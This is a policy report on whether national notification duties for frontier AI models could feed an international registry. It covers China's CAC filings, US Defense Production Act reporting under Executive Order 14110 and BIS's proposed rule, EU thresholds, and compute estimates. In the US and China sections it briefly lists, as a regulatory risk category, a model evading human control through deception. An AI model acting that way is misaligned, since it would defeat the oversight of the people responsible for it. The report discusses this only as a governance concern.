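# Could existing national notification duties for frontier AI models feed an international registry?

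## What frontier-model notification duties are and what a common registry would need from them

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority that an AI model, training run or AI service exists or is being prepared. Since 2022, China, the United States, the European Union and California have each imposed some form of this duty on AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, also runs a voluntary reporting scheme. In this report, a filing is anything a developer submits, whether under a duty or by choice. An international registry, which so far exists only as a proposal, would combine this information in a common record of frontier models or training runs, either open to several states or kept by an international body.

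Registers like this are common in other industries. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps registers of drugs, medical devices and food plants, and to the EU's chemicals law, under which suppliers register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. They argue that a government that does not know which AI models exist, or who is responsible for them, will struggle to enforce rules or trace an accident to its source. They propose national registries that are compatible with one another, and think that countries may eventually adopt a single one.

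Feeding an international registry from national filings would spare developers from filing a separate report, but it would also make the registry depend on national laws that can change. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required the US Commerce Department to make companies report their work on the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the requirement on January 20, 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

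### Frontier models, training runs and FLOP

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, meaning that the same model can draft a contract, write software or discuss a diagnosis. One example is Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, which according to PPC Land has caused concern in Washington and Brussels since its launch in April 2026. The models that fit this definition change every year, so a law needs a more definite threshold that developers can check their models against, most often an amount of training compute.

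A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In a training run, a computer feeds the model examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. For a language model, the data is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers begin with pre-training, which uses a large and varied dataset to give the model general knowledge. Fine-tuning follows, using a smaller, more specific dataset and far less computation, according to the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Laws differ on whether fine-tuning counts as part of the same training run. Deployment is when people start to use the model.

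Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; by that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week.

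Nobody has to count the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out in July 2025 to help developers work out what they owe under the EU's AI Act. For large language models of the dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the annex by the European Commission (2025) offers a rule of thumb:

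training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is itself a sum. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the computer works backwards from the error to correct the parameters. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

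6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of 10^25. A model with 100 billion parameters would get to 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission's other method estimates compute from hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s used about 10^23 FLOP, if the chips ran at half their peak speed.

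A developer chooses or can forecast every number in both formulas before training starts. Heim and Koessler consider this one of the main advantages of compute as a regulatory measure. Companies already budget for frontier runs in advance because a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. At the rental prices they assumed in 2024, the compute cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. An authority can therefore ask to be notified before a run begins. It could hardly do so if the trigger were a test of the model's abilities, because there is no model to test before training.

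Compute is a much weaker measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less useful over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, so a model that stays under a fixed threshold today may match one that exceeded it a few years ago. The article counts Executive Order 14110 as the first working example of a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted on June 13, 2024, contains another.

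### Four things that go by the name of reporting

With advance notice, an authority learns about a training run before it begins. The clearest example is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have reported to BIS any run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months. A filing due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15. But a company that decided on a run in late April and started it in June would have had nothing to file until July 15, after the run had begun.

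In a threshold notice, a developer reports that a particular model has crossed a threshold, as EU law requires. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or the developer expects it to. Because expectation is enough, the notice can be due while the model is still being trained. When the duty began to apply on August 2, 2025, the Commission wanted to hear even from developers who were only planning to train such a model for the European market.

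Registration of a public service covers the product that users see. In China, according to McKernon and colleagues, developers of algorithms that can sway public opinion must report their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. A complete and accurate entry can omit the underlying model's training date and training compute. A model that only a company's own staff use would not appear at all.

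Incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong. The EU's serious incidents include the theft of a model's parameters, and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier models, has a separate category for critical safety incidents. Much of the diplomacy of autumn 2026 concerned this kind of reporting. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders and ministers of 19 other countries also signed, asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, contains commitments to information sharing, reporting and early warning. (The French presidency posted the same text as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).) The signatories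 also agreed to create a shared public repository of model evaluation findings. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration mentions a register of training runs.

A registry of training runs needs advance notice, or a threshold notice that arrives early enough to serve as one, because the run is usually over by the time a developer registers a service or reports an accident. A registry of finished models could use later threshold notices, or service registrations if they identified the underlying model. McKernon and colleagues propose this second kind of registry, with registration required before deployment rather than before training. Incident reports could add to entries in either registry, but they are a poor starting point because they omit models that have caused no trouble.

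### Five questions to ask of each duty

A filing of the right kind may still be useless to a registry if it arrives late, omits the compute figure or is under seal. Five questions show how notification duties differ.

1. What triggers the duty? It may be an amount of compute, the launch of a service or an accident. It may also be a test result. In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of President Trump's Executive Order 14409, a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities helps to determine which models a voluntary scheme covers. Authorities that use different triggers will end up with different lists of models.

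2. When is the filing due? For a registry of training runs the deadline has to fall before the run starts, or at least before it ends. Corrections matter too, because a planned run can grow, slip by months or never happen, and the entry is then wrong until somebody amends it.

3. Who receives it? BIS administers export controls. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and SB 53 sends reports to the California Office of Emergency Services. In China the recipient is the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Each collects filings for its own purposes, and a registry would need an arrangement with every one of them.

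4. What does the filing contain, and in what form? A registry of training runs needs at least the developer's name, the estimated compute with the method behind the estimate, the dates of the run, and some identifier. The identifier is easy to overlook. A company that operates in several places may file on one model in Brussels and again in Sacramento, and without a common name or number the registry would count two models. McKernon and colleagues would ask for much more, including the number of parameters, the training data, the hardware, security measures and test results. As for form, BIS planned to take the first notice by email and then send questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Somebody would have to extract comparable figures from answers like those before they could go into a shared database.

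5. Who else may see it? BIS would have treated the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the US law behind the proposed rule. That law forbids publication unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. The European Commission likewise undertakes to protect trade secrets and public security in what it collects. A filing can thus hold everything a registry needs and remain out of its reach.

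### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| June 13, 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council adopt the AI Act |
| September 11, 2024 | BIS publishes its proposed reporting rule |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | The OECD launches the Hiroshima Process reporting framework |
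| August 2, 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| September 21, 2026 | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries issue the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| November 9, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration |

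## China's algorithm and generative AI filings, from 2022

China's filing system is the oldest mandatory one. It began in 2022 to supervise the algorithms that select what people read and watch online, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) later extended it to chatbots and image generators. The duty to file still depends on offering a service to the public, regardless of the model's size.

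### Three regulations

China's algorithm recommendation provisions took effect on March 1, 2022, and cover software that selects news, ranks search results, dispatches delivery drivers or does similar work. In DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the filing duty falls on services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The text defines neither phrase. Roughly, they mean that a service can sway what many people think or get them to act together.

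A provider has 10 working days after launch to submit its name, the service's form and field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish. It must report later changes within 10 working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days if it closes the service. Once the papers are complete, the national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. A provider that fails to file gets a warning and a deadline. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

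The deep synthesis provisions followed on January 10, 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using AI to create or alter text, sound, images and video. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), translated in AGORA, a database of AI laws, extend the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's product. App stores must also check an app's filing and security assessment, and act against apps that break the rules, for example by refusing to list them.

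AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since August 15, 2023. Under Article 17, providers whose services can shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 procedure. Offering a model through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model, counts as providing a service. But Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

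### How a chatbot gets its filing number

The CAC runs a separate and much tougher filing procedure for generative AI, although the text of Article 17 requires the same filing for a chatbot as for a news feed. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as "dual filing", in which the provider makes an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with the provincial office.

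The fullest account of the procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the procedure. The lawyers described the algorithm filing as largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, however, officials or their contractors test the model itself.

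A Beijing company that has trained a chatbot and wants to release it usually starts with the algorithm filing. For the generative AI filing, it prepares a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial CAC office, so that testers can question the model before its release. If the testers dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, although it may have to repeat this process for a long time.

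The national authorities also review the application. The Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant, which draws on Douyin's Skylark model, went through this process in 2025. Beijing recommended the assistant for filing, and several national bodies, including the central cyberspace office, then reviewed it, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). In Beijing the whole process now takes two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

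Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents, and about whether the company or the CAC starts the generative AI filing. One lawyer said that "practice started first" and that formal law might come later.

Scholars also disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices before launching. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which effectively makes the filing a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account, at least for chatbots open to the public. The difference affects timing, because a provider that follows the 2022 provisions exactly may file after launch,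 whereas the CAC sees a new chatbot before launch. Either way, the CAC sees the model after the main training run.

An app that only calls an already filed model goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, at the local CAC office. According to *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide by 朱 and 吕 (2026), two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents does not normally require a new filing, but substantial retraining may. The public rules set no numerical limit for fine-tuning, so the lawyers would consider whether the model's parameters and abilities have changed and who controls the resulting model.

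### The safety tests

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the company should test. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and replaced a technical document from February 2024 as the main reference for filings. The drafting organisations included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and several state bodies. In the translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, an appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

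- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
- two failings, inaccuracy and unreliability, in sensitive services such as medical information

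The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled output must be free of all the listed risks.

Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model should refuse every question in one set and answer every question in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updates it weekly, and may not train on a data source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

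These results would be of little use to a registry of frontier models. The list of risks does not include help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks or a model evading human control, and the requirements for training data, models and safety measures do not include a record of training compute. In *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a December 2025 review, CSET interprets the standards as a response to the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing out new models.

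### What the public sees and what the CAC keeps

The CAC published the first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the filings were usually a single page with six short answers. The social media company Weibo, for example, explained its list of trending searches as the sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remarked that an outsider could more or less have guessed this formula.

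They then read the user manual for companies, which included screenshots of a much longer form. A provider had to name every dataset used to train the algorithm, give the source of each, and state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. It also had to upload its security self-assessment as a PDF. The CAC publishes none of this. Some observers had assumed that companies had to hand over their code or give officials direct access to the algorithm, but Sheehan and Du found no sign of either requirement.

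The public records for generative AI are also short, but researchers can count and sort them. The research firm Trivium China combined the deep synthesis algorithm filings and the generative AI filings in one spreadsheet, which it used for *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* lists the main columns: registration number, approval date, tool name, company, province, description, and whether the tool serves businesses or consumers. In April 2025 the spreadsheet had 3,739 entries from about 2,353 companies. Most must have been algorithm filings, since the CAC had accepted fewer than 750 generative AI services even by the end of that year.

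These columns hold enough information to map an industry. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* uses a dataset of public-facing models to show who is building what and where, and finds that local governments are competing to attract AI companies. But the columns do not include a compute figure, so frontier models cannot be identified from them alone. They also omit unsuccessful filings, because the CAC publishes only the ones it accepts.

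One model can also have several entries. Bit Wise noted that Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of a consumer app and once as the technical supporter of products for business clients. Anyone counting models from the algorithm filings would first have to merge such entries.

### Growth and new rules in 2025 and 2026

Bit Wise reported 190 filed models in August 2024. There are now more than six times as many filed services. The later totals below all come from CAC announcements, either through MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the lawyers' guide and the business newspaper 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), or directly from the latest notice by the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures for 2024 are the total at the end of 2025 minus the additions during 2025.

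| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps and functions registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | MLex |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 | 朱 and 吕 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 第一财经 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

The CAC accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The newer entries include new kinds of service. Seven that run on the phone itself completed the filing in July and August, and three more did so in September and October, along with one that imitates human interaction. Special measures for humanlike services took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the AI monthly of the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所).

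Enforcement has become stricter too. In April 2026 the central cyberspace office began a campaign against abuses of AI apps, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. 朱 and 吕 report that the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products by the end of the first phase. That total covers violations of every kind, so it does not show how many companies had failed to file.

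On October 28, 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above the filing regulations, to add a provision on AI safety and development, in force since January 1, 2026, as 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reported. The filing system is still based on the older regulations; the CAC's notice of November 2026 cites the 2023 interim measures as its basis.

In July 2026 the CAC asked for comments on a rewrite of the general rules for internet services, which date from 2000. The CAC's summary, carried in 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), describes a new section on AI services that includes labels for AI-generated content and a stronger response to serious AI safety risks. The listed changes do not include training compute. The state planning commission also wants to speed up work on a national AI law.

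### Training runs that leave no record

The Chinese rules have no compute threshold, so a carmaker's assistant goes through the same national filing as the largest chatbot, and nothing in the public list distinguishes the two. A registry of frontier models would have to use other sources to pick out a few dozen relevant entries from more than a thousand.

The exemption for models that stay inside a company, which 朱 and 吕 confirm in principle, is a larger gap. A laboratory could train its strongest model and use it in its own research for months without having to file with the CAC. A model that the company offers only abroad would not require a filing either. Bit Wise thought some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for a result in China.

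In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr, cited by Bit Wise, estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. Academic institutes had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. The estimate is old, and it doesn't show how many of the unfiled models were large.

For open models, the filing may not name the developer, which a registry of training runs needs. If a developer publishes a model's parameters without filing, and another company runs the model as a public service, 朱 and 吕 would have the second company file, so the entry would name only the operator.

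The public record also probably omits most new versions of models. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 reported a change to only one filed service, although more than a thousand were already on the list, and companies update their models far more often than that.

### The case for the Chinese system as a model

Despite these gaps, China has shown that a government can run a large filing system for AI. Provincial offices take in applications from across the country, and the central CAC publishes a single list. Companies submit sensitive material that is not made public. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so users can trace a product back to its model. An international registry would need all of these features, and there is no obvious reason why they would be harder to provide for the far smaller number of frontier models.

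Sheehan and Du suspected in 2022 that the CAC lacked the expertise to understand the filings it received. ByteDance's staff reportedly had to explain their algorithms to officials in metaphors and simplified language. Even so, Sheehan and Du saw the registry as "scaffolding", because once officials had a basic picture of which algorithms mattered, they could see what they were missing and demand more. Later developments support this view. Within about two years of the one-page filings of 2022, China had added a filing process for generative AI that involved test accounts, keyword lists and rounds of retraining. Adding a box for training compute would be a small change by comparison, particularly as the form already has fields for the training datasets.

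The Chinese example is less encouraging about compliance. Companies put up with the procedure because the CAC can keep their products off the Chinese market, and an international registry would have no such power of its own. Confidentiality is a further obstacle. Officials who learn commercial secrets during assessments and inspections may not disclose them or unlawfully pass them on, and China also restricts the sending of data abroad. Without a new arrangement, a foreign registry could copy only the public list. For the list to cover training runs, the CAC would have to collect compute figures and publish them, and the Chinese government would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2 for models that the public cannot use.

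## US reporting under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2024

The US government wanted to know about a model before its developer trained it, which is earlier than in China, where regulators see a new chatbot shortly before its public release. The US tried three instruments in less than a year: an executive order in October 2023, a mandatory survey in January 2024 and a proposed rule in September 2024.

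### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

The reporting duty was a small part of President Biden's order, which ran to more than a hundred pages. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups, but it did not bind companies directly.

The first group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer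 had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these capabilities.

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines networked so they can work on one task. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order also set thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The news report *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) cites an estimate by congressional researchers that 10^26 was slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4,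 its best model at the time. The duty would therefore first apply to the next generation of models.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines for a training run of this size. The department had drafted the rules by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

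### A Korean War law and a survey

The order relied on the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. President Truman signed the Act in 1950 to expand American industry for the Korean War. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, describes the Act's three main parts. Title I lets the President put certain contracts ahead of all others. Title III provides loans and subsidies for producing essential goods. Title VII holds various other powers, including the relevant one here, section 705. This section allows the President to obtain information from any person as needed to administer the Act, including information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Earlier orders had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to BIS.

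BIS had normally used section 705 for one-off surveys of a single industry, each ending in a written assessment. Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) says that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, notes that nobody had to report anything until BIS sent out a survey.

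On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in its usual way, by issuing a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety results. The White House made a similar announcement three days later. The survey was a single round of questions, although both statements suggested a continuing duty. BIS called the survey a "pilot survey" in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

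BIS treats the answers as confidential, but a later letter by SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, gives clues to some of the questions. SIIA asked BIS to revise its questions about general performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities and the role of outside evaluators. It also thought the concept of a "pause" in development deserved less attention than whether a company had the right safeguards.

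### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS intended the rule it published on September 11, 2024, to turn the survey into a standing duty. Companies would have to report every quarter, even if BIS had not identified them.

The duty would fall on "covered US persons", defined as US citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. It would therefore still apply if a US company trained a model at its branch in Dublin or Singapore. It is less clear whether the duty would apply to a foreign subsidiary, because the definition mentions only branches and a subsidiary is a separate legal entity formed under another country's law. The rule would also cover universities and non-profit research centres.

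Either of two "applicable activities" would trigger the duty:

- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second

The first trigger applied to any AI model, whether or not it met the definition of a dual-use foundation model. That definition affected only the questions BIS would ask later. "Training" included both pre-training and fine-tuning.

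In the second trigger, BIS raised the executive order's minimum network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would exclude some clusters, and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, which could add others. The two triggers are fairly consistent, since a cluster at the threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and about a month at 40 percent of that speed. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips.

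The procedure in the Federal Register notice had five steps:

1. On April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, the company emails BIS about any applicable activities it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company a set of questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If the email or the answers are incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 days to send a corrected version. This can happen more than once.
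4. If BIS needs an answer clarified, the company has seven days to reply, but it can ask for an extension.
5. In each of the seven quarters after a notification, a company with nothing to report sends an email to confirm this. After seven such affirmations in a row it can stop, until it has a new activity to report.

Suppose a company plans to start a large run in September and finish it in December. It notifies BIS on April 15. If BIS's questions arrive on May 1, the answers are due on May 31. If BIS finds a gap in the answers on June 5, the company has until June 19 to fill it. If BIS then asks for a clarification on June 24, the company has until July 1 to provide it. On July 15 the company files its next notice, which lists the same run again, with a new date if the run has been delayed. If the company plans nothing further, it sends its first affirmation the following January and its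 seventh in July of the year after that.

BIS had no deadline for sending its questions, and the company did not have to wait for them before training. The rule did not allow BIS to delay or forbid a run.

The questions had to address four subjects, although BIS could add others:

- current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical security and cybersecurity that protect the training process
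- who owns and possesses the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to make it misbehave, and what the company has done in response
- anything else that bears on the models' safety and reliability, or that raises concerns about US national security

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The estimate started at zero because, according to BIS, all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. BIS expected the new survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Companies that had already answered the January survey would only have to report what had changed since.

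BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, using the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations. This is a thousandth of the threshold for other models, so the survey could have covered a different and perhaps much larger set of developers. The notice gave no date or procedure for the survey.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024. The most fundamental objection was that the Defense Production Act did not allow any of this.

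The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Act grants emergency powers, that AI is not an emergency, and that the reporting would continue indefinitely. Members of Congress had made similar complaints about the executive order. At a March 2024 hearing, the chair objected that Congress "wisely has not authorized the Administration" to regulate AI differently from other technologies, according to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Neil Chilson, a witness at the hearing, thought the order would let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

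Mehra's brief makes the legal case in more detail. Every power in the Act depends on its definition of "national defense", which lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Presidents had mostly used the Act when the country was short of something tangible, such as minerals during the Korean War or ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. In Mehra's view, Executive Order 14110 instead dealt with speculative future dangers and with social harms like discrimination and job losses, and it demanded information rather than goods. Mehra also thinks some other recent uses of the Act were unlawful, including President Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and President Biden's to speed up baby formula production, and so would not be persuaded by them as precedents.

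BIS justified its authority mainly by describing what the armed forces need. Makers of military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI models, it argued, and dual-use foundation models could greatly improve these products. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build such models and whether to encourage them to build more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. The government wanted the results of tests for dangerous capabilities as well, because adversaries might use such models to develop weapons.

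Bullock thinks BIS had the better legal argument. Section 705 is broadly worded, and nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single round. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that the authority in section 705 "is strong" but predicted that using it on AI companies would be controversial.

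The text of section 705 seems to favour BIS, at least for the facts that a registry of training runs would need most. A study of industrial capacity would ordinarily cover how many companies can train frontier models, what they plan to train and where their clusters are. The results of biological weapons tests are harder to justify as information about industrial capacity. The complaint about indefinite reporting is a bigger problem for a registry, which is of little use without regular updates. On this point, BIS was going beyond its own past practice.

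According to Bullock, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most affected, commented on the rule but did not object to mandatory reporting as such. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely and that the requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly, which would have made it harder to undo. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was never one to challenge in court.

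The argument came up again when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare noted that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for an AI company to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Biden used only the power to gather information, and a demand under Title I would raise different legal questions.

### Security, burden and frequency

Industry groups worried about how BIS would protect companies' secrets. SIIA objected to sending them by email because, if a company encrypts an attachment and sends the password in a second email, anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. It suggested a secure portal like the one CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses for software makers. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wanted the rule to state that the filings were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under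 which anyone can request government records. BIS had already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act and invited suggestions on how to collect and store the data.

MIRI (2024), a research non-profit concerned about loss of control over advanced AI, agreed that the data was extremely sensitive but did not accept this as a reason to collect less. It proposed three tiers of confidentiality. The highest would hold technical secrets, such as unpublished training methods and perhaps the location of a model's weights. BIS could share the middle tier, including the results of dangerous-capability tests, with selected agencies and trusted partners. The lowest would hold general information that could do little harm if made public. With these tiers, a government could share part of a filing without releasing the rest.

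Commenters disagreed about whether BIS should pass on any information. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, suggested in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS could become a clearing house that sorts safety-critical reports and forwards them to other bodies. According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted BIS to use the information only for the purpose given in the executive order, which was to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

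SIIA, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the estimate of 5,000 hours too low. Spread over 15 companies, it comes to about 333 hours each per year, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The Chamber said one report would involve the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand, plus the lawyers who support them. It also asked whether a company would have to report the same cluster again every quarter. CCIA proposed that a company with no new developments only confirm that the cluster was still running. These requests are reasonable, but even a few thousand hours a year is not much for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

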